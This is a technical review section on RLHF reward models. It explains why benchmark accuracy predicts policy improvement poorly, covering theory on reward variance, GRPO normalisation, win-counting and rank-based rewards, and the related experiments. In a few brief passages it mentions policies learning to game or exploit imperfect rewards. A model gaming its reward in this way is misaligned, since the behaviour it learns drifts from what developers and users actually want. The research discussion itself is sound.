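Under PPO, higher benchmark scores did not reliably produce a better policy. Malik and colleagues trained one policy, Tülu 3 8B, with 17 reward models. Its average on nine tasks was 54.1 before training. Reward models that started from the same model as the policy and shared its training prompts raised that average to roughly 60, even though their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy. These had started from a different model, in some cases Llama 3.1 8B Instruct,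 which has the same pretrained base as Tülu.

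## Why an accurate reward can teach a policy slowly

In Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, highly accurate reward models produced unremarkable policies, and earlier studies, including *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), had reported similar results. Razin, Wang and colleagues explain this mathematically in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025). Accuracy depends only on the order in which a reward model ranks answers, but the policy learns faster when the scores are further apart, especially for answers it often writes. A reward model can therefore rank every answer correctly and still train the policy slowly because the scores are too close together.

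### Accuracy and reward variance

Razin and colleagues assume that every answer has a true reward, $r_G(x,y)$, which reflects what people want. Developers cannot observe it, so training uses the reward model's score, $r(x,y)$, instead. Accuracy is the share of answer pairs that the two rewards put in the same order. Researchers can measure it on pairs from a fixed dataset (static accuracy) or on pairs of on-policy answers, and the two figures can differ considerably.

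Reward variance measures spread instead of order. For one prompt and one policy it is

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] \;=\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

The reward variance is half the squared difference between the scores of two answers drawn independently from the policy, averaged over many such pairs. Each answer counts in proportion to its probability, so two answers with very different scores can add almost nothing to the variance if the policy hardly ever writes one of them.

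Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100, so the variances of different reward models can be compared fairly only on a common scale. Razin and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 500 prompts from the starting policy, then rescaled each reward model's 5,000 scores to a standard deviation of 1. On this scale, an average reward variance of 0.63 means that 63% of the total variance is between answers to the same prompt. The other 37% is between prompts, which doesn't help training because the policy can only choose among answers to the prompt it is given.

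### Three theorems about training speed

The theorems apply to training by gradient flow, an idealisation with infinitely small steps and an exact gradient, averaged over every possible answer. Real training takes larger steps and estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers.

Theorem 1 concerns the time $t_\gamma$ that the policy needs to raise its average reward on a prompt by some amount $\gamma$. Razin and colleagues prove that

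$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; C\cdot\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\theta(0)}(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

The variance is measured under the starting policy and averaged over the training prompts. If it is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The factor $C$ depends on $\gamma$, on the KL coefficient, on the maximum answer length, and on how strongly the policy's outputs respond to changes in its parameters. The theorem covers any language model that computes its token probabilities with a softmax, as practically all do. The same bound holds whether one measures progress by the true reward or by the reward model's score.

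The proof starts from the gradient. For a softmax policy, each answer contributes to the gradient in proportion to its probability times its advantage, meaning its reward minus the policy's average reward. When the reward variance is low, every probable answer has a reward close to the average, so its advantage is close to zero. An improbable answer may have a large advantage, but its low probability keeps its contribution small. The KL penalty doesn't help at the start of training, because the policy still equals its frozen copy and the penalty's gradient is zero. Razin had already proved in 2024, with different co-authors, that low variance means a small gradient. The new proof also rules out the possibility that the small gradient quickly grows into a large one. It does this by showing that the higher derivatives are small too, so the parameters must move slowly for some time.

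This is a lower bound, so low variance guarantees slow progress, but progress can still be slow when variance is high. In principle, $C$ could shrink during training and make up for low variance, though Razin and colleagues saw no sign of this in their experiments.

For Theorem 2 they assume a tabular policy, in which each possible answer has its own adjustable parameter. A real language model shares its parameters among all answers, so this is a strong simplification. It lets them prove that some reward models are fast as well as that others are slow. For any starting policy, they construct two reward models:

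- One ranks every pair of answers correctly but squeezes all its scores into a band of width $1/T$. Its variance is at most $1/T^2$, and the time to improve is at least proportional to $T$, which can be as large as one likes.
- The other gives a score of 1 to a single good answer and scores near zero to everything else, possibly in exactly the wrong order. With 1,000 possible answers, its accuracy can be as low as 0.2%. The policy still improves within a time proportional to $1/p$, where $p$ is the starting probability of the good answer, as long as the KL penalty is weak enough.

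The general version of the theorem allows almost any combination of accuracies, so a very accurate reward model can also teach the policy quickly. Accuracy still matters, because a less accurate reward model is usually easier for the policy to exploit.

Best-of-N selection uses only the top-scoring answer, so the gaps between scores don't matter. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method. This fits Malik and colleagues' finding that benchmark scores predicted best-of-N results far better than they predicted PPO results.

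Theorem 3 implies that no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy. Take two good answers to a prompt, P and Q. One reward model scores P at 1 and everything else at −1, and another does the same for Q. A policy that often writes P but almost never Q gets varied rewards from the P model and improves quickly. It gets −1 from the Q model nearly every time, so it can take arbitrarily long to improve. The results are reversed for a policy that often writes Q but almost never P. The proof gives all the policies the same starting quality, so the difference comes only from which answers each one tends to write. A reward model that trains a large policy well may therefore give nearly constant rewards to a small one that rarely writes the answers the reward model scores highly.

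### A policy with four possible answers

An example shows how variance and accuracy interact. Suppose a policy can give four answers to a prompt, A to D, and only D is good. A small classifier and a less accurate judge score the answers as follows:

| Answer | Probability | Classifier score | Classifier push | Judge score | Judge push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (bad) | 0.40 | 0.02 | −0.0050 | 0.3 | −0.0716 |
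| B (bad) | 0.30 | 0.02 | −0.0038 | 0.5 | +0.0063 |
| C (bad) | 0.29 | 0.03 | −0.0008 | 0.7 | +0.0641 |
| D (good) | 0.01 | 0.99 | +0.0096 | 0.6 | +0.0012 |

The "push" is the answer's probability times its advantage. In a tabular policy, this is the rate at which training raises or lowers the answer's raw output before the softmax (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*).

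The classifier's average score is 0.033, with a variance of about 0.009. The judge's average is 0.479, with a variance of about 0.027, roughly three times as large. The judge moves the policy faster, but mostly towards C, a bad answer, which it pushes up more than 50 times as strongly as D. Once the policy's average reward passes 0.6, D falls below average and the judge starts to push it down. The classifier's pushes are much weaker, but D is the only answer it raises.

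So variance helps only if the reward model is also right about which answers to make more likely. But about 99% of the classifier's variance comes from D, and training can use that variance only when the policy writes D. The chance that a group of eight samples includes D is $1-0.99^8$, or 7.7%. In all other groups, every score is 0.02 or 0.03.

Even if the judge ranked the answers correctly and scored D highest, at 0.8, its push on C would still be about 20 times its push on D, because C is 29 times as probable. Shang and colleagues prove that this imbalance can delay training for an arbitrarily long time. In their simulations, the best answer had a reward of 1, a more probable mediocre answer 0.8, and all others −1. The policy first moved almost all of its probability to the mediocre answer and then stalled. When the researchers wrongly scored the mediocre answer at −1, the policy moved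 directly to the best one, so a mistake in the reward can speed up training. The classifier in the example avoids the delay by scoring C almost as low as A and B.

### Experiments with Pythia and Llama policies

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, an open language model. They treated the scores of ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the true reward. They relabelled the UltraFeedback comparisons to agree with ArmoRM and used 80% of them to train five classifiers. The classifiers differed in the share of training prompts whose answers were sampled from Pythia, which ranged from all to none. The remaining prompts kept their original UltraFeedback answers.

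A sixth reward model multiplies ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts. This preserves every ranking but removes nearly all the spread in scores on those prompts.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Classifier, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
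| Classifier, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Classifier, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Classifier, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

A developer choosing among the classifiers by static accuracy alone would have picked the one with the lowest variance and the lowest accuracy on Pythia's answers.

The researchers trained the policy with REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which takes each answer's reward minus the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. Unlike GRPO, RLOO doesn't divide the result by the standard deviation of the rewards, so a small difference between rewards produces a small update. The policy generated two answers per prompt, and the researchers ran each experiment three times.

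The squeezed version of ArmoRM improved the policy much more slowly than the less accurate classifiers did. In the first couple of epochs (training periods that each cover half of the prompts here), some of the classifiers even raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM itself did. With longer training, however, ArmoRM's score levelled off sooner under an imperfect reward, and it can eventually fall as the policy learns to game that reward. Policies trained on accurate reward models also drifted less from the starting policy in reaching a given level of true reward. High reward variance therefore speeds up early training, but accuracy matters more the longer training runs.

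After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.834 with the improvement in true reward. Averaging variance with accuracy gave 0.940. Accuracy by itself had a negative correlation. These figures come from only six reward models, though, and by the usual approximation a correlation of 0.834 from six points has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.98. Variance alone also did less well when the researchers changed the set-up:

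| Policy and set-up | Variance | On-policy accuracy | Static accuracy | Variance and accuracy combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.834 | −0.283 | −0.507 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.409 | 0.290 | −0.070 | 0.892 |
| Pythia-1B, different reference evaluator | 0.391 | 0.264 | −0.176 | 0.732 |
| Pythia-1B, first tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.259 | 0.050 | −0.507 | 0.286 |

The five trained classifiers in the last row had nearly equal variances, so differences in variance could explain little there. The combined measure worked well in the other three rows.

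The results from the squeezed reward model also need some caution. Scaling the rewards by 0.001 on half of the prompts nearly removes the training signal from those prompts, so slower training is unsurprising. This model also lowers the correlations between accuracy and improvement, since it has perfect accuracy and the lowest variance. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy doesn't always correlate negatively with improvement, and that the relationship depends on which reward models a study includes. The experiment confirms that the mechanism exists, but it doesn't show how often the mechanism explains the failure of an ordinary reward model.

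Shang and colleagues tested accuracy more broadly, with 13 public reward models and four policies of about one to three billion parameters. They devised a measure that does not count a ranking error if the wrongly preferred answer still scores below the policy's average, since training will not make such an answer more likely. This measure usually predicted true improvement better than plain accuracy did, but no version of accuracy reached a correlation of 0.4 with true improvement, and some correlations were negative. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a markedly worse predictor than accuracy on the training prompts.

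Razin and colleagues tested Theorem 3 by training several policies with four public classifiers. The table gives the rise in ArmoRM's score for the three smallest policies, under RLOO and then under GRPO.

| Policy | Algorithm | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | RLOO | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | RLOO | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
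| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | RLOO | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Pythia-1B | GRPO | 0.067 | 0.131 | 0.101 | 0.080 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GRPO | 0.281 | 0.290 | 0.274 | 0.279 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | GRPO | 0.159 | 0.150 | 0.139 | 0.140 |

Under RLOO, each policy had a different best reward model. The best one for Llama-3.2-1B, RM-Tulu-V2-8B, scores 74.5 on RewardBench, well below the 90.9 of GRM-Llama-3.2-3B. RM-Gemma-2B is a real case of the judge in the four-answer example. It had the highest variance for every policy and was also the least accurate on the policies' own answers. Training with it raised its own scores the most, but it was never the best reward model as measured by ArmoRM.

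### Does GRPO's rescaling remove the problem?

GRPO's advantages stay the same when every reward gap in a group shrinks by the same factor, though this doesn't necessarily make reward variance irrelevant. GRPO would cancel the factor of 0.001 in the squeezed version of ArmoRM, apart from rounding and the small constant that implementations usually add to the standard deviation they divide by.

Razin and colleagues ran GRPO only with the four public classifiers, so they did not test whether the squeezed reward model still trains the policy slowly under it. Their implementation notes also describe two answers per prompt. With two answers, GRPO gives the higher-scoring one an advantage of +1 and the other −1 whatever the gap between their scores, so these runs can't show whether wide gaps help under GRPO. GRM-Gemma-2-2B and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B were both 70.0% accurate on Pythia-1B's answers, yet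 training with one raised the true reward about twice as much as training with the other, so something besides accuracy matters. For the two Llama policies, the differences under GRPO were mostly within the variation between runs.

A policy learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same reward, and rescaling the rewards can't change that. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) calculate how often this happens when a checker marks each answer only right or wrong. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, all $G$ answers in a group get the same mark with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$. They applied this formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured success rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight would teach the policy nothing.

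Groups that are not unanimous also differ in how much they teach. When $k$ of the $G$ answers are right, Bay and Yearick prove that the size of GRPO's update is proportional to

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

which is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Without the division, the update would be proportional to $\sigma^2$, the variance. A group with one right answer in eight thus has a weight of 0.33 under GRPO and 0.11 without rescaling, while an even split has a weight of 0.50 or 0.25. Rescaling makes training less dependent on variance but doesn't free it altogether.

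The division also magnifies noise when scores are close but not equal. In the four-answer example, about 87% of groups of eight contain C together with A or B, but no D. The classifier's scores in these groups differ only by the meaningless 0.01 between C and the other bad answers, yet GRPO pushes the policy towards C at full strength. Without the division, that gap would have about a hundredth of the effect of the gap between D and the rest. GRPO can therefore lose one of the classifier's real strengths, which is that it scores D much further from the bad answers than it scores them from each other.

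Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the policy and an eight-billion-parameter classifier as the reward model. Removing the division raised the policy's length-corrected win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval from 48.7% to 52.6%. On creative writing prompts from another benchmark, ArenaHard, the win rate rose from 61.1% to 68.1%, though the error ranges overlap slightly. The division made little difference on mathematics problems with a reliable right-or-wrong reward.

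*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives a more extreme case from recommender systems, where the reward is the share of people who named a recommended item. If only one of 40 people named an item, GRPO's rescaling can give that single vote the same advantage as a unanimous choice. One run with a three-billion-parameter Llama model diverged under this reward. With a control on the length of the recommended lists, a two-billion-parameter model trained normally, so the failure is a worst case rather than the usual outcome.

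Low reward variance also increases the relative influence of training terms other than the reward. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) trained language models to act over several turns and sorted the prompts into six groups by reward variance. The task's contribution to the gradient grew steadily with variance, while the contribution from the KL penalty and a bonus for varied output stayed about the same. The penalty and bonus therefore dominated the updates on the lowest-variance prompts, and the researchers link this to models that produced similar reasoning whatever the input. Training only on the higher-variance prompts improved results across their tasks.

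### Answers the policy never writes

A reward model can only score the answers it receives, so even a perfectly accurate one can't help a weak policy that writes only bad answers. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) points out that common algorithms such as GRPO and PPO make no progress when the starting policy almost never produces a rewarded answer. Researchers call this a problem of support, meaning the range of answers to which the policy gives a meaningful probability.

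Drawing more samples helps if the good answer is rare but not extremely improbable. In the four-answer example, a group of 64 has a 47% chance of including D, compared with 7.7% for a group of eight. If D had a probability of one in 10,000, the chance with 64 samples would be only 0.6%. Shang and colleagues prove that even with exact gradients, which account for every possible answer without sampling, changing the rewards of very improbable answers barely affects the policy within a fixed training time. This is because the softmax weights each answer's influence by its probability.

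This is one reason developers usually train a model on example answers before starting RLHF. Training on examples directly raises the probability of good answers, without the policy having to sample them first.

Tuyls and colleagues tried another remedy, rewarding the policy for variety. They add a bonus for answers whose internal representations in the model are unlike those of the others in the group. Even when no answer in the group is correct, the bonus still pushes the policy toward different answers. On problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, a seven-billion-parameter model trained this way was as likely to solve a problem within 80 attempts as a GRPO-trained version was within 256. But the bonus rewards novelty whether or not the answer is any better. It also applies only to answers the policy has written, so it can widen the search gradually but doesn't supply solutions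 far from what the policy already produces.

Partial credit is a third possibility, and it could give a finely graded reward model a real advantage over a strict checker. A weak policy that never solves the whole task can still learn from a score for getting halfway. Shang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a policy that almost never succeeded did better with partial credit first and all-or-nothing rewards later. But partial credit carried a risk in their own experiments, which trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. When the policy initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, giving half a point for each could lead it to learn only the easier one. Rewarding it only for following both could teach both. When the two instructions were about equally difficult at the start, both schemes tended to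 work.

In some of the uneven cases, however, partial credit taught both instructions quickly while the all-or-nothing reward failed. The result depends on whether the policy already succeeds often enough to learn from complete successes, which a developer can check by sampling from it.

### Why the theory favours neither kind of reward model

The theorems don't depend on how a reward model computes its score, so they apply equally to a classifier's output, the probability of a "Yes" token, a grade in a judge's text, or the result of a mathematics checker. All the learned reward models in Razin and colleagues' experiments were classifiers, so the experiments don't show whether classifiers or generative reward models teach better. The theory is compatible with the idea that small classifiers teach better because their signal is clearer, but doesn't imply that they do.

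Classifiers can produce rewards with low variance in ordinary use. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives two film reviews raw outputs of 4 and 7. Converting these to probabilities gives 0.982 and 0.999, which shrinks the gap from 3 to 0.017. Using the raw outputs as rewards keeps the gap. Huang and colleagues found a different weakness in judges that write grades, which often give several answers the same grade.

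A judge can also appear to have high variance when it is merely inconsistent. If a judge scored each answer 0 or 1 by tossing a coin, its rewards would have a variance of 0.25, the highest possible on that scale, but the policy would learn nothing from them. Razin and colleagues' definition avoids this confusion because it assumes that each answer has one fixed score. To apply it to a judge whose verdicts change, a developer would first have to average several verdicts on each answer. The coin-tossing judge's variance would then fall towards zero.

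Widening the gaps between rewards may not help either. Razin and colleagues found in preliminary tests that multiplying the rewards by a constant did not change their results, and they warn that it amplifies the noise in gradients estimated from samples. They suggest training reward models to leave wider margins between good and bad answers, but did not test this. *GRAM* offers some evidence against the idea, since its judge trained the best policy in that comparison even though its label smoothing discourages wide margins.

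A developer can measure both properties on the policy before training starts. Razin and colleagues used 500 prompts and ten answers to each, which is far less work than a training run. Measuring variance requires only the reward model's scores, but measuring on-policy accuracy also requires a separate judgment of which of the policy's answers are better.

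## Experiments that train one policy with different kinds of reward

It isn't clear from the theory whether classifiers or generative reward models train a policy better, so we have to test this by training the same policy with each kind of reward. The most closely matched experiment of this kind is in *RRC* (August 2026), where Wang and colleagues trained a classifier and a reasoning judge from the same language model, then used each to train the same policy.

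### A better judge that taught little better

Both reward models started from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and learned from HelpSteer3, a set of 40,500 comparisons in which human annotators also explained their choices. The classifier learned to predict only the choices. The judge also learned to write the explanations, so it had more training text for the same answers.

The judge ranked answers much better than the classifier on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. Wang and colleagues then trained a policy, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using GRPO on 7,500 prompts, with eight answers for each. With the classifier, the reward was its score. With the judge, the reward was the probability that an answer beats the policy's most likely answer.

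On AlpacaEval2, a chat benchmark of 805 prompts, the policy won 27.4% of comparisons with a GPT-4 model before this training. It won 30.5% after training with the classifier and 31.4% after training with the judge, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With eight-billion-parameter reward models, it won 33.2% and 35.8%, a difference of about one standard error by a simple estimate. The PPO comparison in *GRAM* also showed a small difference between a classifier and a plain answer-only judge.

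### Why the advantage disappeared

Wang and colleagues blame the step that turns the verdict into a number. By the time a reasoning judge states its verdict, its analysis has usually determined it, so the verdict token is almost certain. In a related model that rates one answer at a time, they found that the verdict probability was below 0.1 for 42.3% of answers and above 0.9 for 46.0%, with only 11.7% in between. As a result, an answer slightly better than the reference and one far better can both get about 0.99.

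The probability also reflects the judge's confidence rather than how much better one answer is. Confidence can be very high even when the difference is trivial, such as a spelling mistake in one of two otherwise identical answers. Removing the written reasoning makes the probabilities less extreme but loses the analysis. Policies trained this way scored 32.4% with the smaller reward model and 35.1% with the larger, about the same as before.

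*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the training of a language model called Beam, describes the same fault. Rewards computed from the judge's preference logits (its raw outputs for the verdict) saturated during training, so answers with little or no advantage in quality received nearly the maximum reward.

Wang and colleagues set two requirements for a good reward. Order preservation means that the better of two answers to a prompt always gets the higher reward. Margin awareness means that the difference in reward is proportional to the difference in true quality, $q$:

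$$r(x,y_i)-r(x,y_j)\;\propto\; q(x,y_i)-q(x,y_j)$$

The second requirement suits GRPO, whose advantages don't change when every reward in a group is shifted by the same amount or multiplied by the same positive factor. A reward that meets it gives the policy the same advantages as the true quality would. A reward that preserves only the order still favours better answers over worse ones, but it can reinforce or discourage some answers too strongly and others too weakly.

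### Counting wins

Their remedy ignores the probabilities and uses only the verdicts. In the version called self-competitive ranking, the judge compares every pair of answers in the group, and each answer's reward is its number of wins times a constant $\alpha$:

$$r(x,y_i)=\alpha\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{1}[y_i\succ y_j]$$

Suppose the policy writes four answers, numbered from best to worst. The first three beat the reference answer and the fourth loses to it, so the verdict probabilities might be 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.02. GRPO turns these into advantages of 0.60, 0.58, 0.55 and −1.73. The policy learns to avoid the fourth answer but learns almost nothing about the difference between the first and the third.

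With win counting, the judge makes six comparisons. The first answer wins three, the second two, the third one and the fourth none. With $\alpha = 0.1$ the rewards are 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

A judge's verdicts can also form a circle. Suppose the first answer still beats all the others, but the second beats the third, the third beats the fourth, and the fourth beats the second. Those three answers would each have one win and get the same reward. To break such circles, the researchers ask the judge about each pair eight times and count the votes. They then accept results starting with the most lopsided. If the votes are 7–1, 6–2 and 5–3 in that order, they accept the first two and discard the 5–3 result because it contradicts them. Leaving out this step lowered the AlpacaEval2 score by 0.6 points with the smaller reward model and 1.9 with the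 larger.

The researchers argue that win counts satisfy both requirements, because a much better answer should beat more rivals. That is doubtful for this version, because when four answers form a consistent ranking, their win counts are always 3, 2, 1 and 0, no matter how much better one answer is than the next.

Their other version, anchor-guided ranking, can keep some of the margins. A fixed reference policy writes a set of anchor answers in advance, and each new answer earns a reward for every anchor it beats. Suppose there are four anchors, each worth 0.1. The first answer beats all four, the second and third beat three each, and the fourth beats none. The rewards are 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0, and the advantages are 1.00, 0.33, 0.33 and −1.67. The fourth answer is scored far behind the others, but the second and third tie, even if one is better. If the policy improves until nearly every answer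 beats every anchor, whole groups of answers will tie. Wang and colleagues still prefer fixed anchors, because anchors from the current policy would improve along with it and keep changing what a given answer earns.

### How large the gains were

The table shows win rates, in percent, for policies that reason before answering. ArenaHardV2 is a set of 500 difficult user requests.

| Reward | AlpacaEval2, 3B reward model | ArenaHardV2, 3B | AlpacaEval2, 8B | ArenaHardV2, 8B |
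|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier score | 30.5 | 7.0 | 33.2 | 7.4 |
| Reasoning judge, verdict probability | 31.4 | 7.8 | 35.8 | 7.8 |
| Answer-only judge, verdict probability | 32.4 | 7.2 | 35.1 | 8.0 |
| Reasoning judge, wins within the group | 36.4 | 8.8 | 38.7 | 9.0 |
| The same with eight votes | 37.8 | 9.8 | 40.0 | 10.4 |
| Reasoning judge, wins against anchors | 35.8 | 9.8 | 39.4 | 11.0 |
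| The same with eight votes | 37.5 | 10.2 | 41.3 | 11.2 |

The paper's headline gains, from 35.8% to 41.3% on AlpacaEval2 and from 8.0% to 11.2% on ArenaHardV2, come from the larger reward model with eight votes per comparison. By the same simple estimate as before, the first gain is slightly more than two standard errors and the second slightly less. The consistency of the results is more convincing: win counting with votes came out ahead in nearly every test, including knowledge and mathematics questions, and did so again with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the policy.

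GRPO training lowered the policy's score on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, from 55.4% to 52.7% when the reward came from the 8B classifier, and to 51.4% when it came from the reasoning judge's verdict probabilities. The score rose to 57.3% when the reward came from counting wins within the group, with eight votes.

Win counting uses many more judge calls than the probability method, so extra computation might explain its gains. To test this, the researchers gave both methods the same number of calls. With the smaller reward model, the probability method then scored 32.8% on AlpacaEval2 with majority voting and 30.1% with averaged probabilities, so extra calls alone were evidently not enough to produce the gains. The number of opponents may still matter, because the probability method compares each answer with a single reference, while win counting compares each answer in a group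 of eight with the seven others.

A more serious gap is that the classifier's scores were never ranked. Sorting eight scores takes no extra judging and gives the same evenly spaced rewards as a consistent set of wins. The best judge-trained policy beat the classifier-trained one by 8.1 points on AlpacaEval2, but some of that lead could come from ranking rather than from the judge.

### Keeping only the ranks of a classifier's scores

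Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, tested ranking on classifiers. GOPO, short for Group Ordinal Policy Optimization, sorts a group of $G$ answers by reward and replaces GRPO's advantage with

$$A_i = 2-\big(\rho(i)-1\big)\frac{4}{G-1}$$

where $\rho(i)$ is the answer's rank, with 1 for the best. The best answer gets 2, the worst gets −2, and the rest fall at equal distances between them. The researchers reason that the Bradley-Terry loss teaches a classifier which of two answers is better, so its order should be more reliable than the size of its score gaps.

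They trained three Qwen3 policies with GOPO and with GRPO, on summarising Reddit posts and on open-ended chat. The reward was an eight-billion-parameter Skywork classifier, except for the smallest policy's chat task, which used another eight-billion-parameter classifier. GPT-5 then compared the two versions of each policy. These are GOPO's win rates at the end of training, averaged over three sampling temperatures:

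| Policy | Summaries | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 56% | 52% |
| Qwen3-4B | 51% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56% | 57% |

GOPO's advantage is modest, and it lost to GRPO at some intermediate checkpoints. But it learned faster, matching GRPO's best validation reward in roughly half the training steps. At that point, GPT-5 rated the policies about equal.

GOPO may learn faster because its updates are stronger, rather than because ranks give it better information. With eight answers, GOPO's advantages are 1.31 times those that GRPO would compute if it received the ranks as rewards. Choi and colleagues show that the expected squared size of the random part of GOPO's gradient is 1.71 times that of GRPO's, and that GOPO's policies drifted from the frozen copy faster. They compared the two methods at equal numbers of steps, not at equal drift. A run of GRPO with its advantages multiplied by 1.31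 would have separated the effect of ranking from the effect of stronger updates, but the experiments don't include one. Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026), in *G3PO*, also point out that ranking does not make the updates less noisy. It does remove the very large advantage that GRPO can give to a single correct answer in a group of wrong ones.

Despite that doubt, discarding the margins did no visible harm. This weakens one argument for classifiers, that their finely graded scores give the policy more information than a judge's verdicts. Most of the useful information in a group of eight answers to one prompt seems to be in their ranking. The result also undermines the claim that win counting succeeds because it takes margins into account, since GOPO ignores them.

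Ranking can still discard useful information about how far apart the scores are. The small classifier in the earlier example scored three bad answers 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 and the good one 0.99. If a group contains each of these answers once, GRPO gives the good answer an advantage of 1.73 and each bad one about −0.6. GOPO gives the good answer 2, but it also gives the highest-scoring bad answer 0.67 because of a meaningless difference of 0.01. It also has to order the two tied answers arbitrarily. Ranking also gives every group the same reward variance, so a prompt with eight nearly identical answers has as much influence as one with real differences in quality.

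Li and colleagues' earlier result suggests the opposite. They improved a chat policy by dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which preserves more of the reward's size. Each group's change beat ordinary GRPO in its own tests, but the two groups used different policies, classifiers and tasks, and neither tested the other's method.

### Other ways to turn verdicts into rewards

*IRPM* (2026) argues for judges that grade one answer at a time, because the number of comparisons needed to judge every pair grows with the square of the group size. The table gives the number of judge calls for a group of eight answers, with one vote each.

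| Method | Judge calls | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Grade each answer | 8 | Grades bunch together or tie |
| Probability of beating one reference answer | 8 | Close to 0 or 1 after written reasoning |
| Place each answer in a stored ranking | About 9 | Needs a ranked set of old answers for every prompt |
| Scheduled rounds, then fitted scores | 20 | Some pairs never meet |
| Wins within the group | 28 | Loses the size of the gaps |
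| Wins against eight anchors | 64 | Ties between answers that beat equally many anchors |

Wang and colleagues present anchors as the version of their method that needs less compute, but this is true only when there are fewer than half as many anchors as answers. Their main experiments used eight of each. With the larger reward model, training still took less time with anchors (10.6 hours) than with the other version (13.2 hours). Training with the classifier took 8.2 hours.

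*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reduces the 28 comparisons to 20 by pairing answers in rounds, as in a chess tournament, and then fits a Bradley-Terry score to the results. Besides producing ties, grading can go wrong when the judge formats its grade incorrectly. In the grading method that *Voting with the Graph* (2025) describes, an answer gets 5 out of 10 whenever the program can't find a valid grade in the judge's text.

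*RankBuffer* (2026) offers the most useful outside check on win counting. It uses a prompted judge, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, to train Qwen3-8B for 200 steps. With ordinary grades, GRPO raised the policy's average over four benchmarks from 35.0 to 53.1. The paper's own method places each new answer among stored answers of known rank, then has the judge sort any that land in the same gap. This method raised the average to 57.3. Counting wins within the group gave almost the same score but used more than twice as many judge tokens.

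These results also favor ranking over grading, this time with a different judge and policy. But the same Qwen3 model supplied the rewards and scored all four benchmarks, so some of the improvement may reflect that model's biases as a judge. The evidence on keeping anchors fixed is mixed. Updating these stored answers during training raised the average score by 2.3 points when the initial answers came from an existing dataset, but lowered it by 1.2 points when they came from the policy.

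Another result from the same experiment complicates Li and colleagues' finding. Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops the division by the standard deviation and changes how answer length affects the update, averaged only 45.7 with the same grades. Bunched grades are a likely cause, because without the division, rewards that are close together produce only small updates.

In the Beam training, the developers also found that grades worked less well than comparisons, because the grades within each group covered only about a quarter of the reward range. Their judge compares each answer with an anchor and picks one of five levels, from strongly worse to strongly better, which preserves some information about margins without using probabilities. For each prompt, they also fix whether the answer or the anchor comes first. If the judge favours whatever comes second, every answer in the group gains or loses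 about equally, and GRPO cancels the bias when it subtracts the group's mean reward.

Some algorithms need no conversion. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with offline DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, and used reward models to choose the better and worse answers. Their eight-billion-parameter judge led to the highest average win rate on ArenaHard and AlpacaEval. *RightDiff* (2026) uses the same set-up and lists the rival sources of preferences, including the Skywork and ArmoRM classifiers and grades from GPT-4o. The judge's success when only its ranking of answers matters is consistent with the diagnosis in *RRC*. However, the rivals differ in size and training data, so the result doesn't show how much the written verdicts helped.

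### A small encoder with the right answer in hand

A much smaller model performed better in *Shaping Explanations* (Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues, September 2025). The researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter policy to explain answers to the Italian medical school entrance exam. A human tutor had written an explanation for each question. A 600-million-parameter encoder converted the tutor's explanation and the policy's into vectors, and the reward measured how closely the two vectors pointed in the same direction.

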